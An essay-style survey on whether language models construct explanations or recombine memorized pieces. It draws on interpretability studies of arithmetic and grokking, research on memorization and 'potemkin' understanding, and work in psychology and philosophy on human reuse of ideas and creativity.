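Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general method or from memory, and found that they do neither. They studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division of two numbers. They located the parts of the network that mattered by replacing each part's activity with its activity on a different problem. The parts they kept accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance. In the later layers, about 200 units per layer (1.5 percent) were enough.

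Most of these units followed simple rules. One became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even, or when the result had a certain remainder. For 226 − 68, rules for results between 150 and 180 and for results ending in 8 would together favor 158, 168 and 178, and further rules would have to raise 158 above the other two. Each rule adds a little to the score of some numbers, and the correct answer usually ends up with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics", and their sorting procedure matched 91 percent of the important units to at least one such rule.

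They tested the account by switching units off. Accuracy started at about 95 percent. Switching off the units for one type of rule lowered it by an average of 29 points on problems where that rule applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off units for several of the rules relevant to a problem lowered it much further. The researchers admit that the categories came from patterns people could recognize, so the models may also be following rules that nobody has named.

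This is almost literally recombination. The model has memorized rules, each much smaller than an answer, and combines them by adding up their scores. Its answers share some causal structure, because one rule affects hundreds of problems, but no mechanism is at work in all of them.

Nobody has shown that models explain things by adding up separate rules. If a model did, "metal" and "winter morning" would each add to the score of "colder", and a rule for metal in a sauna would add to the score of "hotter". With enough rules, the model would be right about all the familiar settings, but it would probably still be wrong about how metal feels to a hand just out of cold water.

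### A network that stopped memorizing

Very small networks can also memorize examples first and then learn a single general method. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves a remainder of 13. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

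Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It treats numbers as positions on a circle with 113 places, so that 55 becomes an angle of about 175 degrees and 71 an angle of about 226. Together they make 401 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41 degrees, the position of 13. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk / 113

The cosine is largest, at 1, when c is the correct remainder. With k = 1, however, the neighboring answer 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, 13. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores about −2. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network, it could only guess. When they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before.

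The change was less sudden than it looked from outside, because the general method grew gradually while the memorized answers were still there. Accuracy jumped when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, cleared those answers away during training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between a memorizing circuit and a general one. Memorizing needs more weight for each new case, while the general method needs the same amount however many cases there are, so with enough cases the penalty favors the general method. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, this account correctly predicted that networks can also "ungrok", or lose the general method. The survey also reports that grokking occurs outside mathematical tasks.

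Grokking is good evidence that the same training process can turn stored answers into a method, but weak evidence that language models learned to explain this way. The small network saw the same few thousand examples thousands of times, and an exact rule covered them all. Few subjects that people ask about have such a rule. Nikankin and colleagues also looked for this kind of change in Pythia-6.9B, using published copies of the model saved during training, and did not find one. The small rules appeared gradually, and the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic already depended on them.

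### Three kinds of understanding

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, arrange such findings in three tiers:

- *Conceptual understanding* means connecting different descriptions of one thing. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting things by facts and keeping track of changes.
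- *Principled understanding* means having a circuit that connects many facts through a rule, as the network with the circle does.

Their main example for the middle tier is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different piece on a square, the model chose moves that fitted the changed board.

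The tiers describe what a model has available, and a model can have a principle available without using it. Beckmann and Queloz emphasize that language models usually solve a problem by several mechanisms at once. They cite work on syllogisms in which a model had a circuit that followed the logical form correctly, but associations with the content outweighed it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if the conclusion was that some apples are institutions. In the same way, a model could contain a correct comparison between bench and skin and still write "colder" about the sauna, because more familiar associations outweighed it. Researchers therefore have to show that a circuit for a principle contributed to the explanation in question, not just that it exists somewhere in the model.

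Beckmann and Queloz also ask whether a system made of many parallel mechanisms can understand anything, since philosophers have long associated understanding with explaining many things by a few principles. They answer that people need simple principles because they cannot keep a thousand rules in mind, and that a language model does not have this limitation. This seems right as far as it goes, since someone who can calculate contact temperatures and also remembers what saunas feel like does not understand sauna benches any less for having two methods. But the number of mechanisms matters less than whether any of them responds to what is different about a new case, and a large collection of narrow rules may not include one that does.

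### Memorized words in written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing may work out one step and recite the next. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find the recited parts. The researchers used OLMo 2, a model with 13 billion weights whose training text anyone can search. For each token the model wrote, they listed the 20 most likely candidates and checked how often each one followed the same preceding words in the training text. A token scored high for "local" memorization if the candidates with the highest probabilities were also the most frequent after those words. Two further scores measured associations with words in the question and with earlier parts of the answer.

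In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list, and it wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local memorization score for the 5 was 0.81, while the score for associations with the question was 0.03, so the model seems to have continued a common phrase instead of counting. Across tasks, local memorization was the main influence on up to 67 percent of the wrong tokens.

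Li and colleagues also compared common versions of four tasks with rarer versions, which used longer numbers, binary numbers, less common fruits or unusual instructions.

| Task | Steps written out, common version | Steps written out, rare version | Direct answer, common version | Direct answer, rare version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 82.0% | 25.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Formulas | 89.8% | 39.3% | 33.3% | 11.3% |
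| Counting | 43.1% | 19.2% | 40.5% | 21.4% |
| Capitalizing book titles | 26.7% | 53.1% | 87.5% | 47.8% |

The large drops on rare versions suggest that the model relied on familiar material, but binary sums are also harder for people, so memorization may not explain the whole difference. The book titles are an odd case because the model could write a well-known title correctly from memory but did far worse when it had to go through it step by step, which shows that writing out steps doesn't guarantee a better process.

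The scores are correlations, and a correct word may also be the most common one, so a high score shows only that memory could have produced a token. Still, the method suits explanations better than most methods do, because they too are long texts in which one word can determine whether the rest is right. In an account of the sauna, that word is the one after "the metal bench feels". "Cold" is presumably more common there in ordinary text, and a model that wrote it might then produce several fluent sentences supporting the mistake.

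### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Feynman's students could state Brewster's law but could not use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested for the same gap in seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples and failed 40 percent of the time when producing or editing examples. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

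Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin" understanding, after the fake villages. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so anyone who misunderstands it will get at least one question wrong. Formally, a set of questions S is a "keystone" if every human interpretation that agrees with the correct one on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in S correctly but its interpretation still differs from the correct one.

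The case of Feynman's students suggests that it is doubtful whether a definition is a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tasks to a comparison group of people, though they present examples of mistakes that they think no person with the concept would make. They also tried requiring correct classifications as well as a correct definition before crediting a model with a concept, and models that met this stricter standard did only modestly better on further questions. This is a better reply to the doubt about keystones because it does not depend on definitions alone.

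The failures are still informative, because a correct definition can be a single memorized fragment, and these models often had the fragment without the ability to use it. But Millière and Buckner warn that a model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A model that receives words as tokens may fail to rhyme because it has poor information about how they sound, even if it represents the rhyme scheme correctly.

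In another test, the models produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and then judged, in a separate conversation, which it was. GPT-4o's judgment conflicted with what it had tried to produce about 32 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when the models had to write, answer and grade their own questions. All of these models are much weaker than current ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how large the gap is today.

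### Explanations that do not guide action

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found that good explanations and good performance can each occur without the other. In the study, an explanation is *coherent* if its steps fit together and *grounded* if the mechanism it names matches the measurements. A model is *competent* if the changes it recommends improve the result.

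In one experiment, language models chose settings for a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Much of what determines the result is hidden from the models. Their choices often worked while their explanations named the wrong mechanism, and the success rate was 31 percentage points higher for actions than for explanations. In the other experiment, the models adjusted the settings for training a neural network, where more of the relevant process is visible, and the success rate was 30 percentage points higher for explanations than for actions. The explanations were equally coherent in both experiments.

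The total difference of 61 points is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 33 to 91, and two tasks can differ in many ways besides how much a model can observe. Explanations of something hidden are also harder to judge. The study does support the simpler point that a coherent explanation is poor evidence either that its author has found the cause or that its author can act on it.

Chacón Sartori proposes that we credit a system with understanding only if its explanations are coherent and grounded and its actions are based on them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition fails the last condition because it describes carrying the 1, which the model didn't do to get 95. That condition is less suitable as a test of construction, because someone can construct a correct explanation of why a bench feels cold without ever acting on it.

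### An invented physics

A more direct test is to ask for an explanation where the memorized one is wrong. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) does this by giving Claude, GPT and Gemini models worlds with different laws of motion. In the simplest, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration (F = ma), as in real physics. A cart in that world moves at a steady speed under a steady push and stops the moment the push ends. The models had to work out the law and then state an orderly set of rules for the world.

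The three models each made five attempts in each of three worlds. Together they passed 6 of 15 attempts in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in a world with Aristotle's physics, and none in the hardest world. Five attempts per world are too few to compare the models' scores reliably, but the models failed in different ways. In the F = mv world, Gemini reverted to F = ma in four of its five attempts. GPT found the right law but failed three attempts because its rules were badly organized, and Claude failed two when it had to formulate the rules.

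Gemini's mistake resembles the answer that metal feels colder even in a sauna, because it applied a familiar law instead of what the case required. Ordinary physics questions would have hidden this mistake, since falling back on F = ma gives the right answer there. GPT's failures look like a different problem, because it identified what mattered in the new world but had trouble connecting it. Constructing an explanation requires both identifying what matters and connecting it.

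## Do people construct explanations in any other way?

Gemini fell back on F = ma in a world where that law was false, and many physics students would have done the same. People learn laws, phrases and ways of arguing from others and reuse them. If human explanations also consist of reused material, then reuse alone can't make an explanation a recitation, because people clearly construct some of theirs. This is a parity argument, which means it relies on judging machines by the standard we apply to people. Its strength depends on how much people reuse and what they do with the reused material.

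### Ready-made phrases

The smallest reusable pieces are phrases such as "as a result" and "it depends on", which linguists call formulaic language. Dwight Bolinger wrote in 1976 that "speakers do at least as much remembering as they do putting together". In 2000, Britt Erman and Beatrice Warren tried to measure how much is remembered. They counted a group of words as ready-made if native speakers prefer it to other wordings with the same meaning. English speakers say "strong tea", although "powerful tea" would be just as logical. By this definition, 52 to 58 percent of the English they analyzed was ready-made.

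The share depends heavily on the definition, and Pauline Foster found only 32 percent in 2001. In 2000, Nancy Oppenheim avoided this problem by comparing people's practice version of a short speech with their final version. Strings of words identical in both made up between 48 and 80 percent of the wording, and 66 percent on average.

People can use ready-made phrases in an explanation they worked out themselves. Someone explaining the sauna bench has to choose between "heat flows out of the hand" and "heat flows into the hand". Both phrases are familiar, and she can only choose correctly by working out which way the heat flows.

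### Two-year-olds and their earlier sentences

Children's first sentences are useful for studying reuse because researchers can record a fair share of what a child has said before. For *Two-year-old children's production of multiword utterances*, Lieven, Salomo and Tomasello (2009) recorded four English children for about five hours a week over six weeks, starting around their second birthdays. They estimate that they captured 7 to 10 percent of the children's speech. For each different utterance of two or more words in a child's last two hours of recordings, they searched that child's earlier recordings for a match.

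If they found no exact match, they tried to build the utterance using two kinds of operation. They could put a word or phrase into the open slot of a pattern that the child had already used, or add one at either end. A boy called Fraser said "A baby dragon", which was new in the recordings. He had already used the pattern "a baby …" seven times, with "frog" and "car" in the slot, and had said "dragon" 18 times, so one operation was enough. A boy called Brian said "No press the yellow one", which took two operations.

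The researchers could derive 85 percent of the two-year-olds' utterances in this way. In each set of recordings, including three from when Brian was older, between 58 and 92 percent of the utterances either exactly repeated something the child had said before or differed from it by one operation.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. *The traceback method in child language acquisition research* (Hartmann, Koch and Endesfelder Quick, 2021) reviews such studies, and the most damaging result it covers comes from Kol, Nir and Wintner. They scrambled the word order of sentences, so that "you can do it the other way" became "other you can way it do the", and could trace almost as many scrambled sentences as unscrambled ones. Their procedure differed from the original, but success stayed fairly high in replications that used the original procedure. Hartmann and colleagues think this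 may be because a few words and word combinations make up much of any conversation, so many sentences will have matches whatever process produced them.

Lieven and colleagues do not claim that the children build sentences with these operations, and they had no properly matched adults for comparison. In an earlier study, a mother's sentences needed many more operations than her child's, but the two samples differed in size and vocabulary. *Recycling utterances* (2014) nevertheless argues that adults, too, produce complex speech fluently by recycling earlier pieces.

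Tracing a sentence to old parts shows that the speaker could have assembled it from them, but it doesn't show that she did. The same is true of finding all the parts of a model's answer in its training data.

### Repeated patterns in human and model prose

People and models repeat sentence patterns as well as words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for recurring sequences. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but follow the same pattern.

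When researchers asked models to summarize film reviews, 95 percent of the results contained at least one common six-word pattern, compared with 38 percent of human texts. In medical reviews, which people also write to a formula, the gap narrowed to 88.3 percent for the models and 83.3 percent for people.

Length explains part of the difference, since a longer text has more chances to contain a pattern. In the news data, 36 percent of human-written summaries contained one, compared with 98.4 percent of the full articles. Per word, GPT-4o's film summaries contained about as many patterns as the human summaries, while Llama-3-70B's contained almost four times as many. Shaib and colleagues also searched the training data of one model, OLMo, and found 75 percent of its repeated patterns among the most common ones in a large sample of that data, compared with 34 percent of other sequences picked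 at random. OLMo therefore probably learned most of these patterns from human writing.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, measured how much of a text one could rebuild from snippets on the web. They chose a minimum length L and counted the words that did not belong to any matching phrase of at least that length:

uniqueness(L) = words in no matching phrase of L or more words / all words

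They added up the results for different lengths and called the total the Creativity Index. When texts were compared against 900 million web documents, professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2 percent higher than models of the time, such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found that the size of the gap depends on L. In one of its comparisons, human stories scored 0.65 and model stories 0.47 when only five-word phrases counted. When the measure covered phrases of up to eleven words, the scores were 0.92 and 0.87.

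Newer comparisons give mixed results. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, used conversations in which a model's replies had replaced one speaker's. Models trained to follow instructions reused more of the previous speaker's grammar than the people they replaced, but not after Eberstadt accounted for the greater amount of grammatical structure in the models' replies. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, found that all 18 models tested used a more varied vocabulary than people did in emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages, although the people were not writing about the same things as the models.

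The models in these studies were often more repetitive than people, though how much more depends on the measure. None of the measures can detect a reused explanation, because a student can reword a memorized explanation or express a new thought in familiar phrases.

### Physics ideas in small pieces

The education researcher Andrea diSessa has studied how people reuse ideas in explanations. In *A Friendly Introduction to "Knowledge in Pieces"* (2018), he writes that people's everyday sense of how the world works consists of many small ideas, which he calls p-prims. Examples include the ideas that more effort gets more result, that the stronger of two influences wins, and that things that are out of balance return to balance. Each p-prim works in some situations and fails in others, and a small change in the question can change which one comes to mind.

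In *The Construction of Causal Schemes*, diSessa describes a class of school students who were asked what happens to cold milk on a kitchen table. They all knew that it would warm to room temperature. The teachers wanted them to discover Newton's law of cooling, which applies to warming too:

dT/dt = −k (T − T_room)

The left side is how fast the temperature T changes, and k depends on the object and its surroundings. If k is 0.02 per minute, milk at 4 °C in a 20 °C kitchen warms by 0.32 degrees a minute, but by only 0.04 degrees a minute once it reaches 18 °C.

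Nobody had taught the students this law. They put a test tube of hot or cold water into water at room temperature and plotted how the temperature of the water in the tube changed. A student whom diSessa calls W then explained why the curve was steep at first and later flattened. He said that liquids like to be in equilibrium, so they "freak out and work harder" when they are far from it and calm down as they get closer.

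W had drawn a curve of the correct shape before, but without giving a reason for it. In diSessa's analysis, he already had the idea that a return to balance slows down, and now combined it with the idea that more effort gets more result:

larger temperature difference → "freaking out" → more effort → faster change

As the class used this explanation, the students gradually stopped talking about effort but kept the link between the temperature difference and the speed of change. Most of them then used it to explain other cases of heating and cooling without help. Another student, R, had thought of nearly the same explanation during the experiment, out of W's hearing.

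This is both recombination and construction. W used ideas he already had and worked out that the temperature difference could play the part of effort. His rule was also useful because applying it requires comparing an object's temperature with that of its surroundings, and the sauna question requires the same kind of comparison. The evidence is thin, though, because this was one of four classes and diSessa inferred W's ideas from a few sentences, although the same ideas had come up in interviews with other students.

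People can also join pieces into a worse explanation than the one they started with. diSessa reports that an interviewer asked a student called J to explain what happens when someone tosses a ball into the air. She correctly answered that after the ball leaves the hand, gravity is the only force on it, and that gravity slows it, stops it and brings it down. The interviewer then asked what happens at the top. J saw that moment as a balance between two forces, so she looked for a second one. She tried air resistance, then settled on an upward force from the hand that fades until gravity overcomes it.

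J had built this account within minutes. After several more sessions, including a lesson on force and motion, she gave a perfect physics explanation. But when asked to leave out an incidental part of it, she went back to her two forces. Her correct answers may have been closer to recitation than her mistaken account was.

Other researchers think novices hold coherent theories. Christos Ioannides and Stella Vosniadou argued in 2002 that children's ideas about force follow a small number of consistent frameworks. On that view, J would have had a two-force theory all along. diSessa et al. (2004) replied in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force* that the claims of coherence "seem strongly undermined", though they agreed that students' ideas are not chaotic. They also concluded that neither "coherence" nor "fragmentation" is well defined. *Conceptual change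 in a microcosm* (diSessa, 2017) compares the rival views on a single episode of learning and again favors small pieces, but diSessa is an advocate of that view and so not a neutral judge.

The parity argument can hold under either outcome. If novices have theories, they apply a stored theory to each new case, much as Ohlsson's students apply a schema of natural selection. The pieces would be larger than diSessa thinks, but people would still be reusing them.

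### Explanations that people think they have

People also have fewer finished explanations in memory than they believe. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 in a series of experiments, the first with 16 Yale graduate students. The students rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further when they had to answer a specific question, such as how to pick a cylinder lock.

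Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker when people rated their knowledge of procedures, such as baking cookies, or of film plots. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that it arises partly because people can see how some of a device's parts work when it is in front of them, and mistake this for something they remember.

A person who feels that she can explain a lock may therefore have only a few fragments and a picture of a key turning. She has to join them when someone asks, and only then notices what is missing. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 that it had not carried. In both cases, a confident report is weak evidence of the knowledge or process behind it.

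People assemble answers to everyday questions in the same way. The Psychonomic Society's *It's Tricky to Build an Explanation Machine* asks why trains are bigger than cars. Few people have memorized an answer, but anyone can compare the two, notice that trains carry more, and offer that as the reason. In a study by Christian Hoyos and Dedre Gentner, six-year-olds had to explain what made a toy tower strong. When they could easily compare it with a similar tower that lacked a brace, they based their explanations on the brace.

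Assembling explanations quickly leads to its own typical mistakes. Andrei Cimpian found that people tend to explain things by their built-in properties, which come to mind quickly. Asked why Americans drink orange juice at breakfast, they often say that its tanginess helps one wake up. According to Cimpian, a better explanation is the work of the citrus lobby in the early 20th century. The tangy answer is probably new to the person who gives it, and each part is plausible, but she has joined the parts without asking whether they explain an *American* habit, and orange juice is just as tangy in other countries.

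### How teachers tell the difference

All people reuse material, but teachers still distinguish between better and worse ways of doing it. Rebecca Moore Howard introduced the term "patchwriting" in the early 1990s for copying a passage and then deleting some words, changing the grammar or substituting synonyms. A student might turn "Metal conducts heat away from the hand faster than wood" into "Metal carries warmth from the skin more quickly than timber does". He can do this without being able to work out that metal would feel hotter than wood in a sauna.

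Howard thinks people often patchwrite when they are struggling with unfamiliar material, and she doesn't regard it as cheating. In 2010, she, Tricia Serviss and Tanya Rodrigue examined 18 student research papers and found that none of them summarized a source. The students had copied, paraphrased or patchwritten individual sentences, which they could do without understanding the source as a whole.

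Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia drew a similar distinction in 1987 between two ways of writing. In "knowledge telling", the writer uses the topic to recall something relevant, checks that it fits, writes it down and uses it as a cue for the next item, until nothing more comes to mind. In "knowledge transforming", the writer treats the text as a problem to solve. If she can't make a claim convincing to the reader, she reconsiders whether she believes it.

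Both writers take their material from memory. A knowledge teller writing about the sauna might put down all three true and relevant fragments about the benches. He could stop there without noticing that he has not worked out which bench feels hotter. The other writer would notice as soon as she tried to write the conclusion.

Michelene Chi's criterion is easier to apply because it concerns what learners produce. She calls learners "active" if they do something with the material, such as underlining or copying it, and "constructive" if they produce something beyond what they were given. For example, a textbook might explain why metal benches feel cold. A student who adds that metal should feel hotter in a sauna is constructive if that point isn't in the book.

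The criterion is harder to apply to a language model, because "what they were given" could mean the question or everything in the training data. Nearly every answer goes beyond the question, even a recited one. Few people could check whether an answer goes beyond the training data, and an equivalent test would be unfairly strict for human learners. Chi compares a student's answer with the lesson, not with everything the student has ever read. The student who mentions the sauna might be remembering a magazine article, and she would still count as constructive. This seldom matters in a classroom, since a teacher has a rough idea of what the students already know.

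### Explaining to oneself

Chi also tested whether people gain anything by going beyond the text. In 1989, she and her colleagues found that students who explained more to themselves while studying worked examples later solved problems more successfully (recounted in Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026, *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*). This correlation could simply mean that better students explain more.

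In a 1994 experiment, Chi and colleagues therefore prompted fourteen eighth-grade students to explain each sentence of a passage about blood circulation to themselves before reading the next. Ten others read the passage twice without being prompted. Between a test before the reading and a test after it, scores rose by 32 percentage points in the prompted group and 22 in the other. The prompted students who explained the most also gained a correct overall picture of how blood circulates.

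The groups were small, and Han and colleagues note that the size of such effects varies with the task and the measure. But the prompts added no facts about the heart. When the text said that a wall divides the heart into two sides, a student might combine that with what she already knew about walls and infer that this one keeps the blood in the two sides from mixing.

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo discusses a puzzle about this kind of learning in *Learning by Thinking in Natural and Artificial Minds* (2024). If a conclusion already follows from what people know, they seem to gain nothing by drawing it, and if it doesn't follow, they have no reason to believe it. Lombrozo's answer is that a mind can contain information without being able to use it for the purpose at hand. Someone who knows all three fragments about benches has what she needs for the sauna question, but she cannot say which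 bench will feel hotter until she compares the temperatures. She can then use the answer in further reasoning.

One could avoid this work by drawing every conclusion in advance, as the builders of Block's table did. But Lombrozo points out that real minds have limited resources and don't know which questions they will face, so they do better to learn on demand. This gives both people and machines a practical reason to store pieces and leave some of the joining for later. She counts explanation, simulation, analogy and reasoning as ways of learning by thinking, and finds counterparts in AI.

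Han and colleagues collect several examples from language models. One is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Having a model try several partial solutions, evaluate them and pursue the promising ones raised its success rate from 4 to 74 percent. The model received no new information about arithmetic, so it had previously made poor use of what it already had.

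However, the improvement did not change the model's weights, while a student who explains something to herself may remember the result next week. A training method called STaR makes such gains last by training a model further on its own written reasoning. But it uses only reasoning that led to a correct answer, so someone has to supply the correct answers. Han and colleagues cite evidence that models often fail to improve their reasoning when they review it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. People run the same risk, as J's invention of an upward force shows.

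### How far the parity argument goes

The parity argument needs two premises:

1. People construct some of their explanations.
2. Some of the explanations that people construct consist entirely of reused material.

These premises imply that an explanation can be a construction even if it reuses memorized fragments. The second premise has enough evidence, because it requires only some cases. For example, a person who has never been in a sauna can work out from familiar facts that the metal bench would feel hotter. The claim that people build *every* explanation from stored pieces would be much harder to defend. The traceback studies can't support it, and neither can the direct-fit account of brains, which leaves deliberate reasoning largely unexplained.

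The patchwriter and W both reused material, but only W worked out how his pieces applied to the case. Defenders of language models sometimes go further and argue that models construct explanations if people do, since both reuse material. This doesn't follow, because a model could resemble the patchwriter, W, or each at different times.

Critics reply that people have more than stored material to work with. Han and colleagues argue that perception and other people continually check human thinking, whereas a model's thinking is a closed loop in which the same system produces and evaluates ideas. They add that people can imagine a situation with their senses, while a model can only manipulate symbols.

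People do have a way of explaining that goes beyond recombining what is in memory, because they can observe new facts. W's class had just watched the water in the test tube change temperature. Students in other classes typically expected it to change at a steady rate or along an S-shaped curve, and a measurement can correct such a mistake where further thought might not. A person can also touch the bench and discover a fact she had never stored.

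But a model can also receive facts it hasn't stored, such as when a question includes the temperature of the bench, and it can learn from the results of its actions if someone connects it to an environment. Han and colleagues themselves include Voyager, a system that builds a library of skills using feedback from its surroundings. The loop is therefore closed only in some uses of models. Outside correction doesn't guarantee a better explanation for people either. Both J and another student, K, faced questions about their two-force accounts. K gave hers up and explained why, while J kept returning to hers over several sessions.

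Perception, action and correction help people acquire true fragments and discover their mistakes, but they don't determine whether someone has worked out an explanation for the case at hand. A person can work out why metal would burn her hand in a sauna she has never visited. A bather who has just burned his hand on the metal can still recite the memorized claim that metal always feels colder.

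## Can recombination produce an explanation that nobody had before?

A student who works out why a metal bench feels hotter than a wooden one in a sauna has an explanation that is new to her, although other people have already published it. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody had it before. The person's thought process can be the same in both cases. Historical novelty is still useful as evidence, because nobody can recite an explanation that doesn't exist yet. If a historically new explanation consists of old parts, somebody or something must have joined them.

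### The case for old materials

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that the mind creates only by combining, rearranging, enlarging or reducing the materials that experience provides. We get the idea of a golden mountain by joining gold and mountain, and the idea of God by enlarging without limit the goodness and wisdom we find in ourselves. Hume admitted one exception. Someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could probably imagine the missing shade from its neighbors. He thought this case of interpolation was too unusual to change his general rule.

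It is hard to think of anything that Hume's list excludes. Every book rearranges letters, and every proof combines steps that the rules of logic permit. His claim becomes informative only when someone specifies how large the pieces are and how the right ones were found.

Ada Lovelace made a similar claim about machines in 1843, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by asking who can be certain that his own original work did not grow out of what he was taught or follow from well-known general principles. He meant this only as a temporary answer to the objection. His more serious point was that people wrongly assume a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences, and so see no merit in working them out. Lombrozo's account of learning by thinking rests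 on the same observation.

Turing also compared minds to piles of nuclear fuel. In a small pile, a neutron sets off a disturbance that dies away, while in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. If each idea prompts 0.8 further ideas on average, one idea leads to a total of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, including itself, before the process stops. If each prompts more than one, the process can go on without limit. Turing thought that most human minds are of the first kind and asked whether a machine could be of the second. In this picture, a mind's creativity depends on how many ideas it gets from the ones it already has.

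Boden separates three ways of having new ideas. A person can *combine* familiar ideas, as physicists did when they compared the atom to the solar system. A person can *explore* a space of ideas with fixed rules, as a chess player does when finding a new opening. Or a person can *transform* the space by changing one of its rules, which allows ideas that were impossible before. August Kekulé did this when he proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, dropping the assumption that they form open chains. Transformation seems to go beyond Hume, but Kekulé still started from an existing rule, which he reversed.

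### The case for conjecture

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that scientific explanations are guesses, which nobody derives from observations or earlier theories and which become knowledge only by surviving criticism. This is closer to Hume's view than it sounds, because Deutsch also writes that people make these guesses by rearranging, combining, altering and adding to ideas they already have. But he denies that the stored ideas determine which guess to make or show that it is right.

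Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a 2023 *New York Times* essay, that ChatGPT could describe and predict but not explain. Someone holding an apple can describe its fall or predict it, but in their view explaining it also requires saying what would and would not happen in other circumstances, and why. They thought ChatGPT could not do this because it dealt in probabilities, whereas good explanations are often improbable. Einstein's theory that mass bends space and time was a very unlikely thing to say about apples, but it explains why they fall.

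This argument conflates two kinds of probability. A sentence may be rare in everything people have written and still be the most likely continuation of a particular text. "Colder" may usually be the more likely word after "the metal bench feels", but "hotter" becomes more likely after three sentences establishing that the bench is in a sauna and that heat flows into the hand. A model that writes out its reasoning also predicts each word from that reasoning, so it can reach a conclusion that would have been very unlikely at the start.

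Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg put the objection in terms of evidence in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They imagined a language model trained on everything written up to 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Asked whether the Earth moves, it would have given the answer found in the great majority of its texts. Their main example of how humans can do otherwise is powered flight. Around 1900 the available evidence and many experts were against it, but Orville and Wilbur Wright believed it was possible, broke it down into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments to solve them.

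The Wright brothers were bicycle makers who watched birds and started from other people's measurements of lift, so they are a poor example of explaining something without reusing existing ideas. Felin and Holweg's example better supports a claim about which ideas people pursue, because the Wrights held a belief that went beyond the data and then built a wind tunnel to get better data. A model that can only predict existing text cannot do that, but a model with access to experiments or a program that checks its work might be able to.

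### Darwin, Malthus and the sheep

Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection is a good case for comparing these views because he recorded which ideas he drew on. He wrote in his autobiography that he had recognized selection as the key to how breeders produce useful animals and plants, but could not see how it might work in nature. Then in the autumn of 1838 he read Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population*, which argued that populations grow faster than their food supply. A population that doubles every 25 years would grow more than a millionfold in 500 years, so most individuals must die early or have no offspring. Darwin saw at once that helpful variations would tend to survive and harmful ones to disappear.

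The explanation has three old parts:

- far more offspring are born than can survive;
- offspring differ from one another and inherit some of these differences;
- a breed changes if somebody chooses which animals may reproduce.

Darwin's new idea was that scarcity could replace the breeder's choice, because the animals that survive it are the ones that reproduce.

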